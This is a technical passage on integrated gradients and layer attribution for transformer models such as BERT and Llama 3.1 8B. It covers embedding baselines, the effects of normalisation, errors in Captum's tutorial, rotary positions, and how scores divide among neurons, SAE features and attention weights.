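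The repaired conditions exclude conductance as a way of scoring a layer's units. In the example with $h_2 = 4x(1 - x)$, the layer goes from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$, and $h_1 h_2$ stays at 0 on every path between them that doesn't reverse. Non-decreasing positivity therefore rules out negative scores, but conductance gives $h_2$ a score of $-\frac{2}{3}$. A supporter of conductance can reply that the condition makes more sense for inputs, which a user can set freely, than for hidden units, which can only take values that the earlier layers produce.

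Even a uniqueness proof would not show whether the scores help predict behaviour. *Matryoshka Attribution* cites a 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that any complete and linear method can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes. Conductance and layer IG are both complete and linear, so researchers have to test them experimentally, for example by removing the units with the highest scores.

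## What happens to position and segment embeddings?

The vector that BERT's first layer receives for each token depends on the token itself, its position in the sequence, and which of two texts it belongs to. Anyone who computes IG for BERT therefore has to choose a baseline position and segment as well as a baseline word, and the choice changes the scores.

### Three vectors in one

Attention depends only on the contents of the vectors it mixes, so without extra information BERT would treat a sentence and a shuffled copy of it alike. BERT therefore has a table of learned position vectors, one for each place in the sequence. A second table holds two segment vectors, with ID 0 for the first text and ID 1 for the second, so that the model can distinguish a question from the passage that answers it.

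The code in Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_bert*, part of a widely used library of language models, looks up a word vector $\mathbf{w}_j$, a segment vector $\mathbf{s}_j$ and a position vector $\mathbf{p}_j$ for each token $j$. It adds them and normalises the sum:

$$\mathbf{z}_j = \mathbf{w}_j + \mathbf{s}_j + \mathbf{p}_j, \qquad \mathbf{e}_j = \mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}_j)$$

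Layer normalisation (LN) works on one token at a time. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma_c$ and shift $\beta_c$ to each coordinate:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z})_c = \gamma_c\,\frac{z_c - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta_c$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The block ends with dropout, which sets random coordinates to zero only during training.

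### When IG at the sum equals IG at the words

If the baseline replaces the words but keeps every position and segment the same, IG gives each coordinate the same score at the sum $\mathbf{z}$ as at the word embeddings $\mathbf{w}$.

To see this, look at the path. A point on the straight line between the two sums is

$$\mathbf{z}'_j + \alpha(\mathbf{z}_j - \mathbf{z}'_j) = \mathbf{w}'_j + \alpha(\mathbf{w}_j - \mathbf{w}'_j) + \mathbf{s}_j + \mathbf{p}_j$$

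The right-hand side is what the model computes when only the word vectors move in a straight line, so both methods evaluate the model at the same states. At each state, the gradients of the output $F$ with respect to $\mathbf{z}_j$ and $\mathbf{w}_j$ are equal, because $\mathbf{z}_j$ is $\mathbf{w}_j$ plus a constant. For the same reason, $\mathbf{z}_j - \mathbf{z}'_j = \mathbf{w}_j - \mathbf{w}'_j$, so the two methods give equal scores. The segment and position vectors don't move, so their factor $(x_i - x_i')$ is 0 and they score 0.

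That zero comes from the choice of baseline. A model that relied heavily on word order would get the same zero.

If the positions and segments do change, and all three vectors move together, the slope is still the same for all three. Write $\bar g_{jc}$ for its average along the path at coordinate $c$ of token $j$. Then

$$(z_{jc} - z'_{jc})\,\bar g_{jc} = (w_{jc} - w'_{jc})\,\bar g_{jc} + (s_{jc} - s'_{jc})\,\bar g_{jc} + (p_{jc} - p'_{jc})\,\bar g_{jc}$$

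The score of the summed embedding is exactly the sum of the scores of its word, segment and position embeddings. This holds even with few integration steps, as long as every score uses the same steps, because the equation is true at each step.

### What normalisation changes

Captum users usually score BERT's input by applying layer IG to the whole embedding block, whose output comes after the normalisation. The integration path is then a straight line between the two normalised states. A straight line before the normalisation becomes a curve after it, so the equality fails.

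A toy example shows how. Suppose each token has two coordinates and the normalisation rescales the vector to length 1. The word vector uses only the first coordinate, which goes from 0 at the baseline to 4 at the input. The position vector uses only the second, which stays at 3. The sum goes from $(0, 3)$ to $(4, 3)$, and the normalised sum goes from $(0, 1)$ to $(0.8, 0.6)$. If the output is the second normalised coordinate, it falls by 0.4. Applied before the normalisation, IG attributes all of −0.4 to the first coordinate, since the second never changes. Applied after it, layer IG attributes all of −0.4 to the second coordinate, where the word vector is always 0.

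In this case the token's total is the same either way. With two tokens, the totals can also differ. Suppose token A goes from $(0, 3)$ to $(4, 3)$ as before, and token B goes from $(0, 4)$ to $(3, 4)$. The output is the product of their first normalised coordinates, which ends at $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. Layer IG after the normalisation gives each token 0.24, while IG before it gives A about 0.206 and B about 0.274. A's normalised coordinate rises early and then flattens out, while B's rises more steadily, so more of B's movement happens when A's coordinate is already large.

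The documentation for attribution packages differs on which layer to score. Captum's FAQ recommends the output of the embedding layer, and its BERT tutorial treats the whole embedding block as that layer. Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, a worked example for another attribution library, uses the word embedding layer. Both choices are legitimate, but they can give different token scores for the same model, text and baseline, even if the integral is computed exactly.

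### Choosing a baseline for position

The simplest option, which suits most questions about text, is to hold the position and segment embeddings fixed, so that the baseline has the same length and layout as the input. The scores then divide up the effect of the words, given their positions and segments.

Another option is to move all three embeddings at once and give each its own score. This needs a baseline position, and none is neutral. In BERT, even position 0, an obvious choice, always holds the marker that opens the sequence, so its vector means "start of text" more than "no position". Adding a position baseline can also change the word scores. Suppose the output is $w \times p$, where $w$ is a feature of the word and $p$ a feature of the position, and both are 1 on the real input and 0 at the baseline. If $p$ is held at 1, the word gets a score of 1. If both move together, the word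 and the position each get 1/2.

A third option is to use a zero vector as the baseline for the whole sum of word, segment and position embeddings. In BERT this fails badly if the baseline is applied before the normalisation, because scaling a vector by a positive number leaves its normalised version unchanged, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. As the sum grows from zero to its real value, the rest of the model therefore receives the same input along almost the whole path, and nearly all of the change in output happens at the very start.

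In the toy example with one token, the path now runs from $(0, 0)$ to $(4, 3)$. The output is 0.6 at every point after the start, but the slopes are not zero. At point $\alpha$, the word coordinate contributes $-0.384/\alpha$ and the position coordinate $+0.384/\alpha$. With 10 evenly spaced steps, the word scores −1.12 and the position +1.12. With 100 steps, the scores are −1.99 and +1.99. The scores grow with the number of steps while their sum stays at 0, so the convergence gap never shrinks. In real BERT, $\epsilon$ eventually stops the growth, but only with far smaller steps than anyone uses.

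Putting the zero vector after the normalisation avoids this problem, but the embedding block doesn't output a zero vector for any token. Each token also gets only one score for word, segment and position together. Using a zero *word* vector and still adding the real position and segment embeddings is much safer, because the sum doesn't pass through zero.

### Captum's question-answering tutorial

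Captum's *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)* uses two of these options on one example. The model is BERT fine-tuned on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, to predict where the answer starts and ends in the passage. The question is "What is important to us?" and the passage is "It is important to us to include, empower and support humans of all kinds." The model predicts "to include, empower and support humans of all kinds", with a probability of 0.72 for the start and 0.73 for the end.

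The first run applies layer IG to the whole embedding block. Its baseline replaces the 23 ordinary tokens with padding and keeps the input's position and segment IDs. For the start of the answer, the tutorial reports the highest scores on "what" and "important" in the question.

The next run scores the word, segment and position embeddings jointly, with a baseline that sets every position ID and segment ID to 0. This removes token order from the baseline, because BERT gets order only from its position vectors. The 23 padding tokens now share one word, one segment and one position, so their states are identical at every layer. A comment in the code mentions randomly permuting the positions as an alternative. That would keep the positions distinct, but each token's position score would depend on the position it was randomly assigned, so one would have to average over many permutations.

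For the end of the answer, the tutorial prints these five top tokens for each embedding:

| Rank | Word | Segment, as printed | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | kinds, 0.49 | and, 0.49 | kinds, 0.85 |
| 2 | comma, 0.34 | final separator, 0.34 | humans, 0.23 |
| 3 | it, 0.33 | separator after the question, 0.33 | full stop, 0.17 |
| 4 | of, 0.29 | of, 0.29 | to (in the question), 0.17 |
| 5 | question mark, 0.25 | comma, 0.25 | of, 0.14 |

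You can't tell from the top row whether the position of "kinds" matters more than the word, because the code divides each column by its own length (its Euclidean norm), as in the film-review tutorial. Raw scores of 3 and 4 become 0.6 and 0.8, and so do raw scores of 0.03 and 0.04. The score of 0.85 means that "kinds" holds about 72% of the squared length of the position column ($0.85^2$), against 24% of the word column, so the position scores are concentrated on one token and the word scores are spread out. Comparing the two embeddings requires the raw sums, which the tutorial doesn't print.

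The segment column wrongly repeats the numbers from the word column, both in this table and in the one for the start of the answer, because the code formats `top_words_val_end` where it needs `top_token_type_val_end`. The tokens and their order are right, but the tutorial never shows a segment score.

The segment IDs also contain a smaller error. The code gives ID 0 to tokens up to index 6 and ID 1 to the rest. The question's six tokens follow the opening marker, so the question mark is at index 6 and the separator after it, at index 7, gets ID 1. BERT's convention puts that separator in the first segment, with ID 0. With the correct ID, the separator would match the baseline and score exactly 0, so it probably would not have ranked third.

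Some of the commentary doesn't match the printed results either. According to it, "what" and the question mark have high word-embedding scores when the model predicts the start, but the top five tokens are "it", the comma, "important", "to" and "us". The commentary was probably written for an earlier run.

The function that Captum differentiates returns the highest start or end logit, whichever token it belongs to. At the baseline, and at blends near it, the highest logit may belong to a token other than "kinds", so the scores add up to the change in the maximum logit rather than the change in the logit of "kinds". Selecting the logit at index 23 would fix this.

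The attention mask, which marks the tokens the model should ignore, is all ones, so the model attends to padding in the baseline. BERT normally ignores padding, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* advises placing it to the right of the text. A baseline with visible padding between the separators is therefore unlike BERT's ordinary training inputs. This doesn't invalidate the scores, but the baseline isn't fully neutral.

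### Why 0.02 − 0.01 + 0.07 isn't 0.3861

Lightrun's *Relationship between LayerIntegratedGradients & configure_interpretable_embedding_layer* reproduces a 2020 GitHub question from a user of the tutorial, who looked at the score of "what" for the start of the answer. The whole embedding block gave 0.3861, while the separate embeddings gave 0.02 for the word, −0.01 for the segment and 0.07 for the position, a total of 0.08.

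Narine K, a Captum maintainer, replied on 2 September 2020 that layer normalisation and dropout come after the sum, and suggested scoring the inputs to the normalisation instead. The user wrote in March 2021 that they were no longer looking into it, so the thread doesn't show whether the suggestion worked.

It would not have been enough. Normalisation is a cause, as the toy example shows, but dropout is not, because the tutorial switches the model to evaluation mode. However, the 0.3861 and the three small numbers have each been divided by the length of a different column, so they are on four different scales and their sum is meaningless. The two runs in the current tutorial also use different baselines, with real positions and segments in one and zeros in the other, so even their raw totals should differ.

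The current code can't produce the −0.01 segment score for "What". The word is part of the question, so its segment ID is 0 in both the input and the baseline, which makes its segment score exactly 0. The user's copy must have differed, but the thread doesn't show how.

The word, segment and position scores add up to the score of the summed embedding if both runs use the same baseline IDs, the scores are taken at the input of the normalisation, and the raw scores are added before dividing by anything. Captum's layer IG can score a layer's input as well as its output. By the equation above, the two totals then match up to rounding error, so comparing them is a quick test of any new embedding code.

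In a second GitHub thread, which Lightrun's *Why choose model.embeddings over model.embeddings.word_embeddings* reproduces, a user reports that the scores of some words changed "quite a bit" between the whole block and the word embeddings. The normalisation can explain this too. The same user got "nan" (an undefined number) for every token when scoring the position or segment embeddings alone. They were testing on DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT that accepts neither position IDs nor segment IDs as inputs. If the IDs can't differ between input and baseline, every position score is 0, so the length of the column is 0 and the tutorial's code would divide 0 by 0, which probably produced the "nan". After a maintainer pointed out that Captum accepts several inputs at once, the user reported that it worked.

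### Positions added twice

The last part of the tutorial computes conductance for each of BERT's 12 layers. Conductance needs continuous inputs, so the code first runs the embedding block on the token IDs, positions and segments to get the finished vectors $\mathbf{e}_j$. It then passes these to the model through the `inputs_embeds` argument.

In the code from Hugging Face, that argument replaces only the word lookup. The block still adds position and segment vectors, and normalises again. The tutorial supplies no IDs at this point, so the positions default to 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the segments all default to 0. Write $\mathbf{s}^{(0)}$ for the vector of segment 0. What reaches BERT's first layer is

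$$\mathrm{LN}\big(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{w}_j + \mathbf{s}_j + \mathbf{p}_j) + \mathbf{s}^{(0)} + \mathbf{p}_j\big)$$

Each token's position embedding is added twice. Passage tokens also receive two segment embeddings, segment 1 before the first normalisation and segment 0 after it. The baseline uses the embedding of position 0 for every token, but the second pass adds the real position embeddings, which partly restores the order information the baseline was meant to remove.

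The convergence gap doesn't reveal the error, because the scores correctly add up for the altered function. The tutorial doesn't address how much the error matters. Its function returns the highest logit, so a change in the predicted answer would also go unnoticed. Running the model once on token IDs and once on the precomputed vectors, then comparing the logits, would show how much the error matters.

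Part 2 of the tutorial avoids the problem by using Captum to wrap only the word embedding layer, passing word vectors as `inputs_embeds`, and supplying the real position and segment IDs. The model then adds each vector once, and positions and segments are the same for the input and the baseline. Part 2 describes the layer heat maps somewhat differently from Part 1, but the two parts also use different baselines, so the doubled positions may not be the reason.

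The error may be left over from a change in Captum's tools. An earlier tool replaced an embedding layer with a wrapper that returned finished vectors unchanged, so passing them in is correct if the wrapper covers the whole block. After the library changed, a maintainer wrote in January 2021, in a thread that Lightrun copied, that the separate embeddings could move to multi-layer IG and that the layer conductance case would also need a fix. Part 1 still has a sentence about removing the hooks, with no code under it. Someone may have removed the wrapper but kept passing finished vectors.

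### GPT-2 and rotary positions

GPT-2 also adds a learned position vector to each word vector, but it has no segment embeddings and doesn't normalise the sum before it enters the residual stream. Therefore, if the baseline has the same positions as the input, layer IG on the state that enters the first block gives exactly the word embedding scores. The joint split into word and position parts also works there, but it is just as hard to say what counts as a neutral position.

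Most current models, including Llama 3.1 8B, have no position vector to split off. They use rotary position embeddings, which Su and colleagues proposed in 2021. The residual stream starts out as the word embedding alone, and position enters inside every attention block. Attention decides how much token $m$ takes from token $n$ by comparing a query vector $\mathbf{q}$, computed at $m$, with a key vector $\mathbf{k}$, computed at $n$. A rotary model groups the coordinates of these vectors into pairs and turns each pair through an angle proportional to the token's position. With $R_m$ for the rotation at position $m$,

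$$(R_m\mathbf{q})\cdot(R_n\mathbf{k}) = \mathbf{q}\cdot(R_{n-m}\mathbf{k})$$

so the result depends on the distance between the tokens and not on where they stand in the text. Take a single pair that turns 30° per position, with $\mathbf{q} = \mathbf{k} = (1, 0)$. The comparison gives 1 at distance 0, then 0.87, 0.5 and 0 at distances 1, 2 and 3. The words are the same in each case and only the distance differs.

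With rotary embeddings, IG holds positions fixed by default, because replacing the words with a baseline doesn't change the rotations. IG at the embeddings therefore scores only the words. Layer IG also holds positions fixed, because each token keeps its index, and so its rotation angles, when its hidden state is blended with the baseline. In both cases, position is part of the function that IG explains rather than the input that it scores. A word can then get a high score largely because it is close to the token that uses it, and the score doesn't separate the effect of its position from the effect of its content.

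*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that explanations should score position as well as words. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes scores backwards from the output by fixed rules and, like IG, aims to preserve their total. Earlier LRP rules for transformers ignored positional encoding, so they lost part of the total. The paper treats each input as a token-position pair, adds rules for learned, fixed and rotary encodings, and reports better explanations than earlier methods on language and vision tasks, with LLaMA 3 among the models. This loss is specific to methods like LRP. IG with fixed positions is complete without position scores, because its total covers only the difference that the words make. The results are therefore a reason to care about position, but not evidence that IG's word scores are wrong.

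One could extend IG to rotary models by treating each token's position number as an input. Unlike token IDs, position numbers can be fractional, because rotary models convert them to angles. The baseline could put all tokens at the same position $c$, making every distance 0, though the causal mask would still carry some order. However, the choice of $c$ is arbitrary and affects the scores. Only distances matter to the model, so its output and gradients along the path are the same for every $c$, but token $j$ gets the score $(j - c)\,\bar g_j$, where $\bar g_j$ is the average gradient with respect to its position number.

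Suppose three tokens at positions 0, 1 and 2 have average slopes of −2, 1 and 1. (The slopes must add up to 0 because moving all tokens by the same distance changes nothing.) The scores are 0, 1 and 2 with $c = 0$, and 4, −1 and 0 with $c = 2$. The total is 3 both times, but the first token's score rises from 0 to 4, which is more than the total. The total effect of distance is well defined here, but how it divides among the tokens depends on $c$.

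Even computing the total would take a lot of computation for long texts. In the usual design, the fastest pair turns by one radian per position, so the angle between two tokens 1,000 places apart goes through about 159 full turns on the way from the baseline to the real positions. The 10 or 50 steps commonly used for word scores would skip most of those turns.

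## Which part of a layer should receive the score?

Within one transformer layer, a score can go to the residual stream, the output of the attention or MLP block, the attention weights or the neurons. The choice determines what the scores add up to and whether a prediction seems to depend on a hundred units or ten thousand.

### Six places in one layer

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. Head $h$ has an attention matrix $A^h$, whose entry $A^h_{ij}$ is the share that position $i$ takes from position $j$. Each row adds up to 1. The head also computes a vector $\mathbf{u}^h_j$ from each token $j$. Apart from a constant, the block's output at position $i$ is

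$$\mathbf{a}_i = \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\,\mathbf{u}^h_j$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that each attention head adds its own vector to the residual stream independently of the others. A score for the attention layer's output therefore splits exactly into one score per head, and each head's score splits into one per pair of tokens.

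Sparse-autoencoder features are not part of the model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite one of the model's vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write this as

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_k f_k(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_k + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

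Each $\mathbf{v}_k$ is a fixed direction called a feature, and $f_k$ is its activation, which is zero for most features on any one token. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ is constant, and the error $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, each with 64 times as many features as the vector being decomposed has coordinates. The errors still accounted for 1–15% of the variance.

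| Place | What one score covers | Total when layer IG scores only this place | Does the network fix the axes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | one coordinate of everything computed so far | $F(x) - F(x')$ | no |
| Attention output | one head's vector, or one coordinate of the sum | change in $F$ when the block's output takes its baseline value | heads yes, coordinates no |
| Attention matrix | what one head moves from one token to another | change in $F$ when the matrices take their baseline values | yes |
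| MLP output | one coordinate of the vector the block adds | change in $F$ when the block's output takes its baseline value | no |
| MLP activation | one neuron, with everything it adds to the stream | same as for the MLP output | yes |
| SAE feature | one learned direction in one of the vectors above | same as for that vector, minus the error's share | no, the autoencoder does |

### When the stream goes around the scored part

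Only scores for the whole residual stream add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. For a single block, the layer IG scores add up to the effect of replacing that block's output with its baseline value. One extra forward pass gives the same total, so the scores are useful only for dividing it among the units.

Totals for different blocks can overlap. Suppose the stream carries $x$ into a layer, the attention block adds $a = x$, and the MLP block adds the square of their sum. The output is $x + a + (x + a)^2$, which is 6 at $x = 1$ and 0 at the baseline $x = 0$. Setting either block's output to 0 lowers the layer's output from 6 to 2, so each block gets a score of 4. The scores add up to 8 because 3 of the attention block's 4 passes through the MLP block and is counted in both scores. With conductance the blocks get 3 and 4, which add up to 7, still more than 6. A chart of such scores for every block in a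 model therefore doesn't show shares of one total.

The scores add up only if they are taken where the vectors are summed. The stream after layer $i$ is $\mathbf{r}^{(i-1)} + \mathbf{a}^{(i)} + \mathbf{m}^{(i)}$, and later layers receive only this sum, so the slope is the same for all three parts. The stream's score therefore splits exactly into one score per part, just as the score of BERT's summed embedding splits into word, segment and position scores. In the example, the stream entering the layer gets 1, the attention output gets 1 and the MLP output gets 4. The attention score leaves out the attention block's effect through the MLP block, so this version measures only direct effects.

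The same argument applies to SAEs. The features, the constant and the error add up to the original vector, so the scores are complete if the error gets a score too. Marks and colleagues treat the error as its own unit. But it is a poor unit for explaining a prediction, because it is a whole vector that nobody has interpreted.

### The same total on different axes

Suppose a hidden state is $(3, 0)$, its baseline is $(0, 0)$, and the rest of the network multiplies it by output weights $(1, 0)$. The output is 3. Every slope is constant, so IG gives the first coordinate 3 and the second 0.

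Rotating both the state and the weights by 45 degrees changes the state to $(2.12, 2.12)$ and the weights to $(0.71, 0.71)$. The output is still 3, but each coordinate now scores 1.5. The score is split equally between two units instead of going entirely to one, even though the two networks compute the same thing.

Rotation can also turn zero scores into nonzero ones. With the same state and output weights $(0, 1)$, the output is 0 and both coordinates score 0. After the rotation, the weights are $(-0.71, 0.71)$ and the scores are −1.5 and +1.5.

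The totals agree in general because rotating two vectors together leaves their dot product unchanged. If $R$ is the rotation, $\Delta\mathbf{h}$ a step of the hidden state and $\mathbf{g}$ the gradient there, then

$$(R\,\Delta\mathbf{h})\cdot(R\,\mathbf{g}) = \Delta\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{g}$$

This holds at every integration step, so the totals of layer IG and conductance do not depend on the axes. The baseline has to rotate with the state, which happens automatically when the baseline is the model's state on another text.

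A transformer's residual stream can be rotated in this way. Blocks read from it and add to it through learned matrices, and Elhage and colleagues note that rotating all of these matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. (They set aside normalisation, which depends slightly on the axes in some models.) The model's behaviour therefore gives no reason to prefer coordinate 17 of the stream as a unit over some mixture of coordinates 17 and 18.

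Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, use this freedom to choose better axes. They insert a "virtual layer" that rotates a hidden state to new axes and back again, which leaves the network's function unchanged, and then score groups of the new axes. For IG with a zero baseline, the score of group $k$ is

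$$R_k = (U_k^\top \mathbf{h})\cdot(U_k^\top \bar{\mathbf{g}})$$

where the columns of $U_k$ are the group's axes and $\bar{\mathbf{g}}$ is the average gradient. The score depends on which subspace the group spans, but not on the axes inside it. One of their methods searches for the subspace with the highest average score over a dataset. Another splits an image classifier's evidence for "basketball" into four subspaces that respond to the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball.

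The results of such a search need checking on new data, because a high score is weak evidence by itself when the direction was selected for that score. In the example where the output is 0, a search on that one state would choose the direction halfway between the two original axes, which scores 1.5.

### Real residual streams are not quite symmetrical

Trained models do favour some coordinates of the stream. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and a stream 1,280 coordinates wide. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates reached absolute values above 6, far more extreme than one would expect if the model stored information in random directions.

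They then trained a model with a normalisation that has no preferred axes, and rotated its weights. The loss changed only slightly, by less than it varies between models trained from different random starting points. The computation doesn't need these axes, so something in training must favour them. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update of each weight separately. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* supports this explanation. In a 12-million-parameter model trained on short stories, the special coordinates disappeared when plain gradient descent replaced Adam.

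A high score for one stream coordinate may reflect a real regularity in the trained weights, but an equivalent model with rotated weights would not show it. Outlier coordinates also make the choice of baseline matter more. Using a similar sentence as the baseline may cancel the outlier value, while a zero baseline leaves all of it in the score.

### Why neurons have axes of their own

The MLP block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neuron axes generally changes the block's output. For example, two neurons that use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, turn inputs of $(1, -1)$ into activations of $(1, 0)$. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. In general, no change to the surrounding matrices can compensate for the rotation. The axes of Llama's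 neurons are fixed for the same reason, because those neurons come from multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate.

Researchers call such axes a privileged basis. The MLP output loses it, because a matrix mixes all the neurons on the way back to the stream. Write $h_n$ for the activation of neuron $n$ and $\mathbf{w}_n$ for the vector it adds to the stream per unit of activation, so that the output is $\mathbf{m} = \sum_n h_n \mathbf{w}_n$ plus a constant. If all the neurons in the block move together, neuron $n$ gets the score

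$$\Delta h_n\,(\mathbf{w}_n\cdot\bar{\mathbf{g}})$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{g}}$ is the average gradient at the MLP output. Adding this up over all neurons gives $\Delta\mathbf{m}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{g}}$, which is also the total over the output coordinates. Scoring neurons and scoring output coordinates therefore divide the same total in two ways.

The same total can be divided very differently among neurons and among output coordinates. Suppose only one neuron changes, by 2, and each unit of change adds $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ to the residual stream, while every output coordinate has slope 1. The neuron scores 4, and each of the four output coordinates scores 1. In Llama 3.1 8B the output vector has 4,096 coordinates, so one important neuron's score could be spread over thousands of them.

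The output could instead give the shorter list if many neurons all added to one coordinate. An axis that the network fixes may also lack a clear meaning, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Marks and colleagues turned to SAEs for this reason, and the crowdworkers they hired rated SAE features as significantly more interpretable than neurons. Only experiments can show how the scores are spread in practice.

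### Neurons against outputs on subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues compared the options on Llama 3.1 8B, using the subject-verb agreement benchmark of Marks and colleagues. It has four templates:

| Template | Example | The verb must agree with |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | parents |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | managers |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | athlete |
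| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | secretaries |

For each template, they used 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, and set aside another 40 pairs for testing. They scored every unit with IG-activations, averaged the scores over the 300 pairs, and took the $k$ highest-scoring units as the circuit. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two units.

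To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived. Their measure, faithfulness, is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the average logit difference for the circuit $C$, the full model $M$, or the model with every unit ablated ($\varnothing$). If the full model has a difference of 4, the fully ablated one 0 and the circuit 3, faithfulness is 0.75. They also ablated the circuit itself, which should destroy the preference. Circuit papers call this second test "completeness", but it has nothing to do with scores adding up.

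Circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs at similar faithfulness. Each layer has 3.5 times as many neurons as output coordinates, so as a share of available units the activation circuits were about 350 times smaller. The comparison is fair because both kinds of circuit are measured against the same fully ablated model and the same full model. The map from neurons to outputs is linear, so setting all of a block's neurons to their averages has the same effect as setting all its output coordinates to theirs. Comparisons with the residual stream or attention outputs are less clean, because ablating all of those removes different information.

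The result held with a zero baseline instead of the paired sentences, and also with ablated units set to zero instead of the average.

Arora and colleagues hypothesize that circuits built from MLP activations are smaller than those built from MLP outputs because the activations have a privileged basis. This fits the algebra above, since both sets of scores sum to the same total. A direct test would be to score the activations along randomly rotated axes. If the hypothesis is right, the circuits should grow to roughly the size of the MLP output circuits.

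How the scores are distributed fits the hypothesis as well. Scores of MLP activations vary more than scores at the other places and include more extreme values, so a short list of top units captures more of the total. The top units also sit at different depths:

| Place | Where the top 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units lie |
|---|---|
| MLP activations | spread fairly evenly over the layers |
| MLP outputs | mostly in the last two layers |
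| Residual stream | somewhat more in later layers |
| Attention outputs | irregular, with a few layers far ahead |

In a 500-unit circuit for the "secretaries near the cars" template, the neurons at "secretaries" and "near" were mostly in the middle layers, and their descriptions often concerned whether a noun is singular or plural. Those at "cars", where the model predicts the verb, were mostly in late layers and concerned the form of the verb. Someone who scored only MLP outputs would mainly see the late stage and could wrongly conclude that the model determines agreement only in the late layers.

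The researchers repeated the comparison on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. In the 2-billion-parameter model, circuits of MLP activations were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. They were also much smaller in the 9-billion-parameter model, though the paper gives no exact ratio. Using SAEs with 65,000 features instead of 16,000 on the smaller model barely changed the size of SAE circuits.

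This changes how one should read an earlier result that favoured SAEs. On Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 features and error terms explained most of the model's performance on agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. But a footnote defines "neuron" as any coordinate of a hidden vector, whether or not it follows a nonlinear function, and they trained their SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. The neurons in the comparison were therefore coordinates without privileged axes. The feature circuits also included error terms, which Marks and colleagues warn can't be compared fairly with neurons, and removing those of the residual stream severely damaged the circuits.

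On Llama 3.1 8B, SAE circuits were somewhat smaller than circuits of MLP activations when both used IG, but Arora and colleagues closed that gap with another attribution method, RelP. SAE circuits may therefore be slightly smaller, but MLP neurons need no extra training and leave no error term.

Marks and colleagues say that the computation needed for IG-activations grows with the number of steps and the depth of the model, but not with the number of features. This is evidence that all the features of one component move together, as in layer IG.

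### Scoring the attention matrix

Attention weights have their own axes, because each weight belongs to a particular pair of tokens. A large weight shows only that one token attends strongly to another, and the rest of the model may not use the information that token receives. The weights are therefore not a reliable measure of importance, though people often read them that way.

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, applied IG to the weights instead. For one layer of BERT, they scale the attention matrices of all heads from zero to their real values, while the model otherwise runs on the real text:

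$$\mathrm{Attr}^h = A^h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A^h}\, d\alpha$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. With 20 steps, a text of 128 tokens took about a second on one graphics processor.

Because the vectors $\mathbf{u}^h_j$ stay fixed, scaling every weight by $\alpha$ scales the block's output by $\alpha$, apart from the constant. The scores in row $i$ of a head's matrix therefore add up to the layer IG score of that head's output at position $i$ with a zero baseline. The scores for the whole layer add up to the effect of switching off its attention block. The method splits the ordinary score of an attention output among the tokens that the information came from.

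One weakness is that each row of attention weights adds up to less than 1 everywhere along the path except at its end, which never happens in the model itself. Another is that the gradients are computed as if the weights were independent, although in the model raising one weight lowers the others in its row.

In one example, BERT classifies two sentences as contradictory. The separator token receives high attention but low attribution scores. The highest scores connect "don't" in the first sentence with "I know" in the second, which is a much more plausible reason for the answer than the separator token.

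Hao and colleagues also used the scores to choose which heads to remove, ranking each head by its highest entry, averaged over 200 examples. Accuracy collapsed when they removed the two highest-scoring heads in every layer, but stayed high when they kept only those two. They compared their ranking with one based on the gradient times activation of the attention weights. On MNLI, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, BERT with only 10% of its heads reached about 60% accuracy with their ranking and about 40% with the gradient-times-activation ranking. Guessing gives about a third. The two methods were roughly even on the other datasets, so the advantage of integrating along a path may depend on the task. Heads that mattered on one dataset of sentence pairs tended to matter on the others, but not on a dataset of film reviews.

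They also joined the highest-scoring pairs from all layers into trees that show how information reaches the token BERT uses for its answer. In these trees, tokens mostly connect to near neighbours in the second layer and to more distant ones in later layers. The algorithm adds scores across layers, but each layer's total is the effect of switching off that layer alone. These totals overlap, as in the example with the attention and MLP blocks, so the sum over a tree is not a share of the prediction.

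### What Captum's tutorial shows for heads

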